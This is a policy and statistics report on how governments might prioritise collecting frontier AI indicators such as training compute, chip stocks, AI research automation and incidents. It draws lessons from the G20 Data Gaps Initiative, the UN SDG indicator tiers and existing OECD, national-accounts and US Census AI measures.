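# Prioritising data collection for frontier AI: which measures to build first

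## What frontier AI indicators are and who would use them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can do many kinds of task, from writing text to producing computer code or operating other software. Few developers can afford to build one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments initiated at their 2023 summit on AI safety, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

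An indicator is a figure, such as the inflation rate, that is produced repeatedly with a stated definition, unit and method so that readers can compare one period with another. A company's remark that its latest model needed far more computing power than the one before is not an indicator, because readers can't compare it with another company's remark or next year's. Routine collection means gathering a figure on a fixed schedule, by a fixed method, from a known set of respondents or sources. Candidate indicators for frontier AI include how much computing power exists, what developers train with it, how much AI research AI systems do, and what goes wrong.

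An AI chip is a processor that performs many calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was originally designed for computer graphics. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A training run is the computation in which a developer feeds data to a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, could have done so.

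### One model, from chip order to incident report

Suppose a company decides to build a new model called Alder. The model and all its numbers are invented.

The company needs 100,000 AI chips, which it may buy or rent from a specialised provider. Indicators at this stage could include the number of chips by type, owner and location, and the amount of electricity the data centre will draw. The chip maker has the sales record, the data-centre operator has the inventory, and the electricity company has the application for a grid connection. Quite possibly, none of these firms knows what the chips are for.

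Training follows. The developer gathers and cleans data, then begins pre-training, the long first stage in which the model picks up general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Say that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, that the developer keeps the chips at 40 per cent of that speed on average, and that pre-training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is

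100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developer has all four numbers. A provider that rented out the chips would know how many it rented and for how long, and could calculate that at full speed they would have performed at most about 8.6 × 10^26 operations. The public usually has less information than the provider, because public data on training compute is sparse.

The company then uses Alder internally, before anyone outside has heard of it. Staff use it to write code and run experiments. Indicators at this stage could measure how much research work the model does and how much computing power its internal use takes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a set of metrics for this stage, including a breakdown of a company's computing by purpose: the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of finished models, and service to customers. A growing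 company will use more computing for all of these, so a rise in internal use relative to customer use is better evidence that AI is taking over research tasks than a rise in internal use alone. The paper rates the metric's feasibility as moderate to high because companies probably already track computing closely to control costs and plan their infrastructure. However, they may lack a common way to sort it into categories.

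Release is the step that everyone can see. Anyone can record a model's release date, price, terms of access and scores on published tests, but only the company knows the number of users and tasks. If the company lets people download the model, even its own counts will be incomplete, because copies will run on machines it does not monitor.

Some months later, a hospital's booking software, which another firm has built on Alder, wrongly cancels several hundred appointments, and the hospital reports it. This is an incident under any definition if patients missed treatment, but only under the wider definitions if a clerk noticed in time. Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting as documenting failures and misuse that were potentially harmful, during development as well as deployment. That wording covers the near miss at the hospital and would also cover a failure inside the developer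 before release. Several parties hold the relevant facts. The hospital knows the damage, the software firm knows what its product was meant to do, and the developer may have the logs. The developer also knows roughly how often customers use Alder. That number, the exposure, is the denominator of any incident rate, and without it nobody can judge whether ten such reports in a year are many or few.

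### Four ways of getting a figure

A statistician can get data on the same quantity in different ways. The four-way division used here is a working one and isn't taken from any particular source.

A survey asks chosen respondents a fixed set of questions. It suits information that existing records don't contain, such as how much researchers feel AI helps them in their work. Its results depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, discusses a large survey of AI experts in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this gap reflects a real difference between the two events, because automating an economy takes more than capable machines. But the study also reports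 that different framings of the same definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

Records kept for another purpose, such as sales ledgers, electricity contracts, customs declarations and computing bills, are often cheaper because the firm does not have to measure anything new. Their categories, though, suit the original purpose. An invoice for computing time shows the hours and the price but may not show whether the customer used those hours to train a model or to answer users' questions.

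When reporting to a regulator is mandatory, the law defines what firms must report and sets the deadline, and a firm that doesn't report risks a penalty. Of the four routes, only this one can force an unwilling firm to disclose what happens before release. It is also the slowest to set up, and it works less well where the law's definition is vague. Some arrangements fall between mandatory and voluntary reporting. Developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues class as non-binding. Signatories undertake to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

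Outside estimates use public traces such as research papers, company accounts and announcements of new data centres. An independent group can publish such estimates quickly and without anyone's permission, but their accuracy is limited by the quality of those traces. Spending figures, for instance, allow a rough estimate of a company's total computing, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that they don't show in detail how the company uses it. Sarma and colleagues expect that inferring research automation from indirect signals will be far less reliable than developers' own monitoring.

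### Three users and their decisions

A forecaster predicts the year in which an AI system will gain a capability, such as completing a software project of several weeks without help, and decides whether to change that date when new figures arrive. Sarma and colleagues rate the trend in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific predicted years as a weak one, but caution that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for new capabilities. They also say that forecasts assuming slow progress would need revision if the share of AI research that AI systems substantially automate rose above 50 per cent. Language models did the main drafting of their RAND text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it, so its ratings are best read as a reviewed synthesis of other people's work. For the forecaster, a long and consistent series matters more than precision, because an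 estimate of training compute that is off by the same factor of two every year still gives the right growth rate.

A regulator has to decide which models carry extra duties, and some rules do this with a threshold on training compute. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, Alder would be above it. To choose the number, the regulator needs to know how many models are on each side of it now and how many will cross it next year as training runs grow. The regulator also needs accurate figures for each firm, because a company near the threshold will dispute an error of a factor of two. Finally, the regulator needs to know whether the threshold still captures the models it was meant to cover. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer each time it answers. Training compute doesn't include this, so a threshold based on it may come to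 miss capable models.

A government planning its power supply has to decide where and when to build grid connections. If each of Alder's chips, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site needs 150 megawatts. The planner needs data on capacity by place and expected opening date, early enough to build the connections, and a national total of chips is of little use for this. Officials who prepare for emergencies would mainly want data on incidents by sector and severity, to decide which services should rehearse for an AI failure first. Bengio and colleagues note that such preparations are hard to design while nobody knows which risks are the most likely or the most consequential.

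### The 2021 proposal and the gaps that remain

The proposal that governments should monitor AI development in this way goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic. They observed that governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow. They distinguished measurement, which means gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes.

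Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018, the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The following year, the US standards agency NIST evaluated more than a hundred such systems and found large disparities between demographic groups. Both were audits at a single point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted results like these continuously. They also suggested keeping a national record of harms and tracking where developers use large amounts of computing power, as an early warning of who was about to build highly capable systems. They thought the most likely failure was a measurement office producing figures no policymaker had asked for, so they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a specific policy need.

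Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials mostly examine what an ordinary customer could obtain, without seeking privileged access to corporate information. That was easier to defend when researchers could work out a model's training compute from the paper describing it. An ordinary customer of Alder would see its release and almost nothing of the earlier steps. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, calling at a minimum for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower protection. Its purpose is to keep governments able to restrain AI development, and readers who do not share that aim may find the list too long. But advocates of restraint are not the only ones who want better reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers from across the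 world, also calls on policymakers to establish reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

According to Bengio and colleagues, outsiders know little about how developers build, test and safeguard the most advanced AI models, and least of all about those used only inside the companies. For most risks, there is also limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are. Developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets. Several jurisdictions have recently introduced reporting rules, but it is too early to judge their value. Reporting would not close every gap, because developers themselves cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards.

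Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to issue an interim update because one report a year could not keep up. Sarma and colleagues likewise consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. But publishing figures more often takes more work, as does adding new ones. Someone has to write each definition and keep it current, check the returns and publish the results. Engineers and lawyers in the same few companies have to answer every request, and they will lose patience well before they have answered every useful question. A statistical office could begin collecting some of the candidate measures now, but others have a definition and no regular supply of data, and others still lack an agreed definition. No government can build all of them at once, so some will have to come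 first.

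## How international bodies sort measures by readiness

Statistical bodies have had to choose among unfinished measures before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, wanted data on risks that existing statistics covered poorly. In 2015, United Nations members adopted development goals much broader than the statistics available to track them. In both cases, officials sorted the measures they wanted by how close each was to being usable. Enough years have passed to check how well the sorting predicted which measures would be produced.

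### The two columns of the G20 Data Gaps Initiative

In April 2009, G20 officials asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together national financial authorities, to look for gaps in the data. The IMF and FSB's report, *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009), made 20 recommendations. The two bodies thought policymakers had been left unprepared by a lack of data on, for instance, complex financial instruments and the links between large institutions in different countries. They did not think poor statistics had caused the crisis.

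The 2009 report grouped the recommendations by subject. By March 2011, IMF staff had also sorted them by readiness. *The G-20 Data Gaps Initiative* (Leone, 2011), a set of slides for senior officials, lists eleven recommendations in a column for subjects that already had a statistical framework and ongoing collection, and eight in a column for subjects whose framework needed further development. The remaining recommendation, on progress reports, was in neither column. Below, we call the first column "established" and the second "harder".

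The Financial Soundness Indicators are a typical entry in the established column. They describe the health of a country's banks and of the companies and households that borrow from them. The IMF had published a compilation guide in 2004, so the task was to get more countries to report, and to do so more often. IMF and FSB's *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2011), a progress report with the same title as the original, found that 18 G20 economies were reporting the indicators, three more than a year earlier, and that ten of them reported at least quarterly. The IMF's survey of cross-border investment, which records how much residents of one country hold in securities issued in another, is in the same column. It had run every year since 2001, and the task was to run it twice a year and publish the results sooner.

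One recommendation in the harder column was to develop measures of leverage and maturity mismatch across the whole financial system. Leverage is borrowing relative to an institution's own capital. A maturity mismatch arises when an institution lends for years with money that it may have to repay within days. An accountant can calculate both for a single bank, but there was no settled way to measure them for the system, which includes "shadow banks", lightly regulated lenders outside banking. Another recommendation in this column concerned the distribution of household income, wealth and consumption. National accounts give totals for all households, which don't show whether the people who owe the debts can repay them.

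Work went ahead in both columns at once, on different timetables. Leone planned to improve actual collection and enhance the existing frameworks in 2011 and 2012, and to finish the new frameworks and start collecting data with them between 2012 and 2014. Meanwhile, IMF staff asked the G20 governments about their priorities. According to the IMF and FSB progress report, three subjects stood out as high priorities: the financial sector including shadow banks, the connections between financial institutions, and balance sheets for each sector of the economy. These largely matched the priorities in Leone's slides from a few months earlier, which had listed four, including government finances.

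The governments also accepted that some recommendations were still experimental and should have lower priority "at this stage" for data collection. These included leverage and maturity mismatch, although Leone had listed both as priorities. The two positions are compatible if Leone meant that the conceptual work was the priority, since it made little sense to send banks a questionnaire before settling what the answers should contain.

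### What became of the harder column

By June 2011, the harder recommendations had reached very different stages, as the progress report shows.

| Subject | State of the work in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| Rare but severe losses, and the spread behind averages | IMF staff close to finishing conceptual guidance for an expert meeting |
| Leverage and maturity mismatch | Concepts finished for banks' international balance sheets, unfinished for shadow banks |
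| Complex structured products | Declared complete after securities regulators published disclosure principles |
| Links between the largest global institutions (two recommendations) | Draft reporting template ready, collection planned from 2012 |
| Cross-border exposures of companies and non-bank institutions (two recommendations) | A workshop held, an inventory of existing data made, a reference document planned |
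| Household distribution | Two expert groups at work, results due by the end of 2012 |

The recommendation on structured products was completed without producing a data series. Its only intended output was guidance for regulators on what issuers of these securities should disclose. Counting completed recommendations as new statistics would therefore overstate how many new statistics exist.

The template for the largest global institutions advanced fastest of the measures that required new data. Governments strongly wanted it, and the IMF and FSB ranked it among the most important parts of the initiative. A working group of supervisors, statisticians and specialists in system-wide risk drafted the template, and in April 2011 the FSB agreed to take it further, with full operation planned for the end of 2014. The drafters began with banks and left other institutions for later. A measure that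 required new data therefore did not have to wait long if enough people needed it and the first version was narrow.

Data on household distribution took longer to develop. The second phase of the initiative began in September 2015 and aimed to collect data regularly, with a minimum common dataset for each subject. The FSB's *Addressing Data Gaps*, a summary from towards the end of that phase, lists household distribution among the subjects in serious difficulty in 2020 and 2021. The FSB attributes the difficulty to the pandemic, which delayed the whole programme by six months, but the expert groups' first results had been due eight years earlier. Household distribution then became one of four priorities for a third phase, along with climate change, financial technology and inclusion, and access to private and administrative data.

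In November 2022, G20 leaders welcomed the workplan for the third phase, which contained 14 recommendations. By the time of the latest progress report, announced in the IMF's *The Third Phase of the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-3) Delivers Insights* (2025), fourteen economies were compiling and publishing energy accounts, and nine more were working on them. For household distribution, the agencies had built a tool that aligns survey data on individual households with the national totals. Much of the plan for the following year was still to finish or refine methods and reporting templates, and to publish estimates that the IMF calls experimental. Sixteen years after the first report, statisticians were still developing the means to produce one of the figures it had requested.

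The columns predicted the early pace fairly well. In 2011 the IMF and FSB progress report noted that data were arriving more slowly where the framework was unfinished. The columns predicted the later trouble less well. The FSB's list of subjects in difficulty in 2020 and 2021 also includes sectoral accounts, government debt and operations, and commercial property price indices, all of which belong to subjects in the established column. Sectoral accounts had a recognised framework but required collecting an enormous amount of data. Commercial property was probably in the wrong column from the start. The real estate recommendation covered both homes and commercial buildings, but by 2011 the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' joint institution, was receiving house prices from 14 G20 economies and commercial property prices from one. A handbook for residential indices was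 nearly finished, but discussion of a commercial one had not begun.

Outside critics worried instead about whether anyone could use the data. Moschella and Clegg (2013), in *The Managers of Information*, called the initiative a "job half done". Reporting was good for the core indicators on banks but poor for the rest. For the years 2006 to 2012, only five G20 states had submitted figures on the assets of non-bank financial corporations, four on household debt payments as a share of income, and three on household debt relative to national output. Speakers at a conference for users of the indicators had warned that risk had moved to the areas with the weakest coverage, and had presented analyses in which the indicators did little to explain how the crisis unfolded. The IMF also lacked the expertise to interpret what it collected, since only about two per cent of its research output between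 2005 and 2008 dealt with how financial disruption spreads.

Some of this evidence is weak grounds for judging the initiative. The conference papers date from 2009 and the research figures are older still, so they describe the situation the initiative started from. The reporting counts are more relevant, but they stop three years after it began, and Moschella and Clegg called their own judgement an evaluation of work in progress. Their more lasting argument is that when nobody is sure how to define a systemic risk, institutions tend to build on the data they already collect.

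### The tiers of the Sustainable Development Goals

The United Nations used a finer scale for a much larger set of measures. The 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) cover subjects from poverty to climate change and have 169 targets. In March 2015 the UN Statistical Commission, the organisation's highest statistical body, created the Inter-agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), made up of national statistical offices, to choose indicators for the targets. The group first met in June 2015 and had to deliver a complete framework by March 2016. In that time it held three public consultations and received more than 12,000 comments.

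Many of the resulting indicators had no method for measuring them, so in 2016 the group began to sort them into tiers. The latest counts and the definitions below, except that of the third tier, come from IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026). The third tier's definition and the counts at adoption come from IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review for the Statistical Commission's March 2026 session.

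| Tier | Concept and method | Data | At adoption | 30 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Clear concept, internationally established method, standards available | Countries produce them regularly, covering at least 50 per cent of countries and of population in every region where the indicator is relevant | 83 | 165 |
| II | Same as Tier I | Countries do not produce them regularly | 59 | 61 |
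| III | No internationally established method or standards yet, but work on them under way or planned | No test | 83 | 0 |
| Mixed | Different components in different tiers | Varies | 5 | 8 |

The data test for Tier I has two parts, coverage of countries and coverage of population, and an indicator must pass both in every region. If six small countries in a region of ten report every year, coverage of countries is 60 per cent. But if those six have only 30 per cent of the region's people, the indicator fails, even if coverage is good in every other region. Tier II can therefore include a wide range of indicators, from those that no country collects to, presumably, those that miss the threshold in only one region.

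Between adoption and 2026, the share of indicators in Tier I rose from 36 to 71 per cent. Tier II stayed almost the same size, as indicators entered it from Tier III and others left for Tier I. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, described one round in which 17 indicators moved from Tier III to Tier II. One of them was on secure land rights, for which the responsible agencies had developed a global method through an international consultation. The expert group also turned down other requests in that round and explained what the agencies still had to do.

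### How Tier III became empty

The expert group adopted criteria in March 2017 for moving an indicator out of Tier III. National statistical systems had to take part in developing the new method. The agency responsible then had to test it in at least five countries, including one in each region, explain how it had become an international standard, and supply full documentation. Agencies struggled to find countries that would volunteer for testing, because a pilot takes time and money from the host country.

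Countries could not start reporting on a new indicator until the group had approved its method. Gennari and co-authors, in a paper for a 2019 congress of statisticians, described reclassification as the group's biggest focus over the preceding three years. According to the IAEG-SDGs review, almost 100 indicators were reclassified between 2017 and 2019. This figure appears to cover tier changes in general, so it isn't a count of completed methods.

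Some targets had no indicator ready to report in the meantime, so the Statistical Commission asked the expert group whether existing indicators could stand in until the proper ones were finished. IAEG-SDGs' *Global Proxies for Tier III Indicators* describes how the group identified the goals with the greatest need, chiefly those on climate and oceans, then checked with the responsible agencies whether each candidate had an agreed method and available data. A proxy gives users a figure years earlier, but it may remain in use after it has served its purpose. According to the 2026 review, many of the more complex indicators still have data gaps or rely on proxies, even though their own methods now exist.

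By 2020, no indicator was left in Tier III. The review credits cooperation between agencies, governments and experts, and much of the credit seems deserved, since setting an international statistical standard normally takes years. This period produced new methods for measuring conflict-related deaths and violence against children. But the update log in IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification of SDG Indicators* (2023) shows that the July 2020 edition incorporated the results of a comprehensive review, including deletions. The comprehensive review's rules allowed changes where an indicator failed to measure its target, lacked data or had become methodologically unworkable. The empty tier therefore shows that every remaining indicator had a method, not that all 83 original Tier III indicators acquired one.

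Tier III has also stayed empty because, in the next comprehensive review in 2025, the expert group excluded any proposal that would have entered at that tier and required sufficient global data for any addition. This protects national offices from requests they cannot meet, but it also means the framework no longer has a place for a measure that people need and nobody yet knows how to define.

### What the 2026 review found

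Many of the 26 experts who wrote the 2026 review had helped to set up the framework, which makes their criticisms more persuasive than their praise. They call the framework a major achievement on balance, but trace its main problems to governments negotiating the goals and targets first. Statisticians contributed 29 technical notes and a check of data availability, but they worked mostly as volunteers or at short notice and had no formal part in the decisions. Once governments had agreed on the targets, the expert group could not reopen them, however difficult they were to measure.

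Many targets were very difficult to measure. The review cites an estimate that only about 30 per cent of them state a quantity to be reached. Others combine several aims in one sentence. The expert group had hoped for one indicator per target but soon found that a single figure could not cover targets with several aims. Some members' governments also instructed them to oppose politically sensitive indicators, while agencies lobbied national ministries for indicators whose methods the group doubted.

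The resulting framework was too complex for many countries to implement, and the money that governments and agencies had expected for measurement largely did not arrive. A 2016 estimate put the cost of producing the Tier I and II indicators in 144 low- and middle-income countries at 2.8 to 3 billion dollars a year. Such estimates existed while the framework was being developed, but according to the review, they did not necessarily influence which indicators the group chose. The tiers do not record cost either, so an indicator that needs one more question in an existing survey can have the same Tier II label as one that needs an entirely new survey.

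Gaps in the data remain, and their size depends on the test. The review reports that almost 70 per cent of the indicators have good coverage, close to the share in Tier I, but it also cites a count in which only about 55 per cent have sufficient data at country level. For the goals on gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice, less than 30 per cent of the trend data exist, even though a "trend" here requires only two data points since 2015, a low bar for judging whether a change is speeding up. The review recommends that future frameworks have a smaller core of high-value indicators, supplemented by more specialised sets, and that statisticians be involved before targets are set.

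### Readiness and importance

The IAEG-SDGs classification uses tiers only to help plan the work. It states that "All indicators are equally important", so Tier I indicators do not rank above those in Tier III. Countries may also draw up their own tiers, because data that are scarce worldwide may be plentiful in one place. An important indicator can be far from ready, as the one for conflict-related deaths was. Civil society groups had pressed for it and the 2026 review describes it as difficult but essential, yet it needed new methods before anyone could report on it consistently.

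The G20 initiative's template for the largest global institutions was in the harder column but near the top of the governments' list. A measure can also be ready but only modestly useful, as the Financial Soundness Indicators were in 2009, if the analyses at the users' conference were right. The indicators covered banks well because banks already reported to regulators.

However, a readiness label can affect which subjects get attention. A Tier III indicator had to wait for approval before countries could report on it, and until then its subject was missing from the published figures or represented by a proxy. Users who see only the finished figures may conclude that the missing subject doesn't matter. The labels can also encourage the habit that Moschella and Clegg described, of putting effort into familiar series because they are quick to extend. The remedy is to record a measure's importance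 separately, based on the decisions it would inform. The later discussion of sequencing covers how to weigh importance against readiness.

### Three classes for frontier AI measures

The G20 columns and the UN tiers can be adapted into three working classes for frontier AI measures. Neither body has applied these classes to AI.

| Class | Definition and method | Data | Closest UN tier | Closest G20 column |
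|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Agreed | A source already supplies them regularly | Tier I | Established |
| Defined but not collected | Agreed | No regular supply | Tier II | No separate place |
| Needs conceptual work | Definition, unit or method not yet agreed | Any figures are hard to compare | Tier III | Harder |

The middle class of measures, those with an agreed method but no supply of data, is the reason for not using the G20 columns unchanged. These measures need a collector, respondents and perhaps a law, and more research into their definitions will not help much. A measure without an agreed definition needs that research and some trials first, because a law requiring it immediately would produce returns that nobody could add together.

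One test for placing a measure is whether two analysts with the same records and written definition would reach the same number. In one version of the invented story of the model Alder, hospital appointments are wrongly cancelled but a clerk notices in time. If the definition of an incident leaves open whether near misses count, one analyst counts the event and the other doesn't, and the measure needs conceptual work. If experts settle the point and the analysts agree, but no hospital or developer has to send in reports, the measure is defined but not collected. It becomes ready once reports arrive on a schedule and someone compiles them the same way each time.

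The UN test's threshold of 50 per cent of countries makes sense when there are nearly 200 of them, but it does not carry over to frontier AI, which has only a few developers. If four of six hypothetical developers reported their training compute, coverage would be 67 per cent, even though the two missing ones might have done most of the training. Each measure's readiness class therefore has to come with its coverage, preferably as a share of the activity being measured as well as of developers.

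The experience with commercial property prices is a reason to classify each component separately. For example, a count of incidents and an incident rate are two measures, because calculating the rate also requires data on exposure. The UN group deals with the same problem through its mixed category, but a planner can learn little from a mixed label about what to do next.

Each classification also needs a date, because a measure's readiness can change. In their 2009 report, the IMF and FSB described data gaps as an inevitable result of changing markets and institutions, and urged that collection stay adaptable. A measure can stop being ready when its source stops publishing, or when the thing it counts changes so much that the old definition no longer fits. This could happen to training compute if models do more of their computing while answering.

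## What statistical agencies and the OECD already measure about AI

Official statistical agencies already publish figures on AI. Most cover who uses it and what it adds to the economy, and very few cover how developers build the most capable models. A government that wants frontier indicators will probably turn to these agencies first, so it helps to know what they have chosen to measure and why.

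### The OECD's roadmap and index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, develops many of the standards that national statistical offices share. Its *Going Digital Measurement Roadmap 2026* proposes ten actions to help countries monitor digital transformation and its effects (OECD, 2026). The OECD argues that national statistics have to adapt to digital economies and be detailed enough to show where digital divides exist and whom the disruption puts most at risk. Statistical offices get that detail by asking people and firms how they use technology. The roadmap also calls for new data infrastructure that can quickly monitor digital activities and data flows, wherever they happen. This proposal is the most relevant to frontier AI, since a developer may train a model far from its home country. But the roadmap covers digital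 transformation as a whole, so frontier development can be only a small part of it.

*The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026), released in February, is meant to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have carried out the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles first adopted in 2019. It is a composite index of many indicators, some of which already existed in the OECD's online AI Policy Observatory and some of which are new.

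Anyone who builds a composite index has to put the indicators on a common scale, weight them and decide how to handle missing values. Suppose an index averages three indicators scored from 0 to 1, and a country scores 0.8 and 0.6 on two of them but does not report the third. The country gets 0.7 if the statistician leaves out the third indicator, but 0.53 if the statistician fills it in with the average of similar countries, say 0.2. A single missing country, like a single missing developer, could account for much of the world's frontier activity.

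A national score is also the wrong unit for many questions about frontier AI, because it can't show whether a country's computing power belongs to one developer or to a hundred universities. The OECD's separate work on computing capacity and incidents, covered in later sections, comes closer to answering such questions.

A Brazilian study shows how officials can choose a national set of AI indicators. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) started with 56 candidates that a government-affiliated research centre had drawn up. They compared how often each one appeared in the AI strategies of twelve other countries with the average for all candidates. They then added indicators from the strategies that used numbers most heavily, considered how feasible each was to collect, and ended with 30.

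Pelissari and colleagues treat an indicator's prevalence among governments as a first measure of its strategic relevance. This makes countries easier to compare, but an indicator that no government has adopted scores zero, however useful it would be. The original candidate indicators came under seven headings, including adoption, skills and employment, and knowledge production, but neither computing power nor incidents had its own heading.

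Some indicator sets do cover frontier AI specifically. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators of how prepared their governments are. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This helps a regulator compare institutions, but it measures whether a reporting system exists, not how many incidents occur.

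### AI in the national accounts

National accounts are the framework used to calculate gross domestic product (GDP). Most countries still use the System of National Accounts 2008, which counts software and research as investment but does not mention AI. The 2025 revision makes AI a distinct type of software and data a separate asset (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025, *Making AI Count*). Once countries apply it, spending on building AI models should appear on its own line in the accounts.

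The recommended way to value data is to add up the costs of producing them: labour, purchased inputs, wear on equipment and, for commercial producers, a mark-up for expected profit. If the developer of the invented model Alder spent 100 million dollars on preparing its training data and the mark-up were 10 per cent, the data would be valued at 110 million dollars. That value would be the same whether Alder became the best model in the world or failed. Coyle and Poquiz consider this circular, because the real value of training data depends on how well the resulting models perform.

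Several of the gaps they identify concern the inputs to AI. Data centres for one system may be in several countries, so it is hard to assign the investment to any of them. AI developers do not fit standard occupational categories. In the UK and the EU, the accounts combine research on software with purchases of software copies. Other gaps concern use. Agencies ask firms whether they use AI but seldom what they buy or how much they spend on it. Household consumption statistics mostly omit free services, and in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service, compared with an estimated 400 million weekly users. When a model improves at an unchanged price, ordinary price indices miss the improvement, so real output is understated.

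The largest gap may be in data on how work is organised. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with steam power, where tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more steam engines in use and more cotton produced, but measuring the rise of the factory system would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. They recommend surveys of tasks and time use, along with better cross-border tables. Their argument is mostly about how national accounts work, so the size of each gap remains unknown.

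The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical agency, is trying to apply some of this in a thematic account of AI, which would regroup figures from the national accounts around that subject. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, sets out the plan. The ONS has identified several product categories relevant to AI and intends to keep the account consistent with the core national accounts. It still lacks data detailed enough to separate AI from the rest of those categories, and it has yet to settle questions of definition, residency and economic ownership.

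Alder can illustrate the last two. Suppose an American company trains it on rented chips in a British data centre. The chips count as British investment if a British firm owns them, and the rent counts as a British export. But the finished model, the most valuable result of the work, belongs to the American company and so is not a British asset. An account that follows these rules may be correct and still give a British official little information about the training done in Britain.

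For now, analysts infer AI's effect from broader figures. Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) reported that information and communications, a sector that includes AI firms along with many others, contributed almost half of Britain's 0.4 per cent growth in the second quarter. According to City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI's growth contributions questioned*, a new ONS estimate puts investment in digital infrastructure at £11.6 billion in 2024, up from £6.3 billion in 2019. The estimate includes cables and software as well as data centres, and a data centre may store bank records rather than train models. The ONS published *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026) in August as part of the same series. Of the three classes used in this report, AI's contribution to the British economy belongs to the one for measures that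 still need conceptual work.

### One American survey question, three wordings

Measurement of firms' use of AI is much more developed. The US Census Bureau has asked about it for several years in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey samples 1.2 million businesses and sends the questionnaire to a different 200,000 every two weeks, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the software developer Willison (2026), traces how the wording of the question changed.

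Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), this wording referred to production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) notes that it also left out marketing materials and tax records. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". In October 2026, it also changed its term for the technology.

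| Wording | Period | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI, in producing goods or services | Early 2024 | 4.6% |
| AI, in producing goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| AI, in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| AI, in any business function | 5–18 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence", in any business function | 19 October–1 November 2026 | 24.2% |

The first three figures come from EIG and the last two from IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), gives 18 per cent for November 2025 to January 2026.

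Between September and November 2025 the figure rose by 7.3 percentage points. That rise has two parts:

7.3 = effect of the new wording + change in actual use.

The two series have no period in common, so they can't be used to separate growth in AI use from the effect of the new wording. If the old trend of about 0.27 points a month had continued, growth would account for roughly half a point of the increase and the wording for 6.8 points. But the trend may not have continued. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the share of workers at firms using AI, based on the old question, had recently fallen by a point to 11 per cent.

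Even a correct estimate of what the old question would have given in November 2025 would not be enough to adjust the earlier figures. Suppose it would have given 10.5 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent from the new question. If the new wording always adds 6.8 points, the early 2024 figure under that wording would have been 11.4 per cent. If it always multiplies the result by about 1.65, the figure would have been 7.6 per cent. AI use would have grown by about half by November 2025 in the first case and more than doubled in the second.

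To link the series, the Bureau would have had to give each wording to a random half of the sample during the same weeks. The difference between the halves would measure the effect of the wording, apart from sampling error. Several rounds would begin to show whether that difference grows as use spreads, which would help the Bureau choose between adjusting one series by a fixed amount and multiplying it by a fixed ratio. With 200,000 businesses in each round, the sample was probably large enough to split for a few months.

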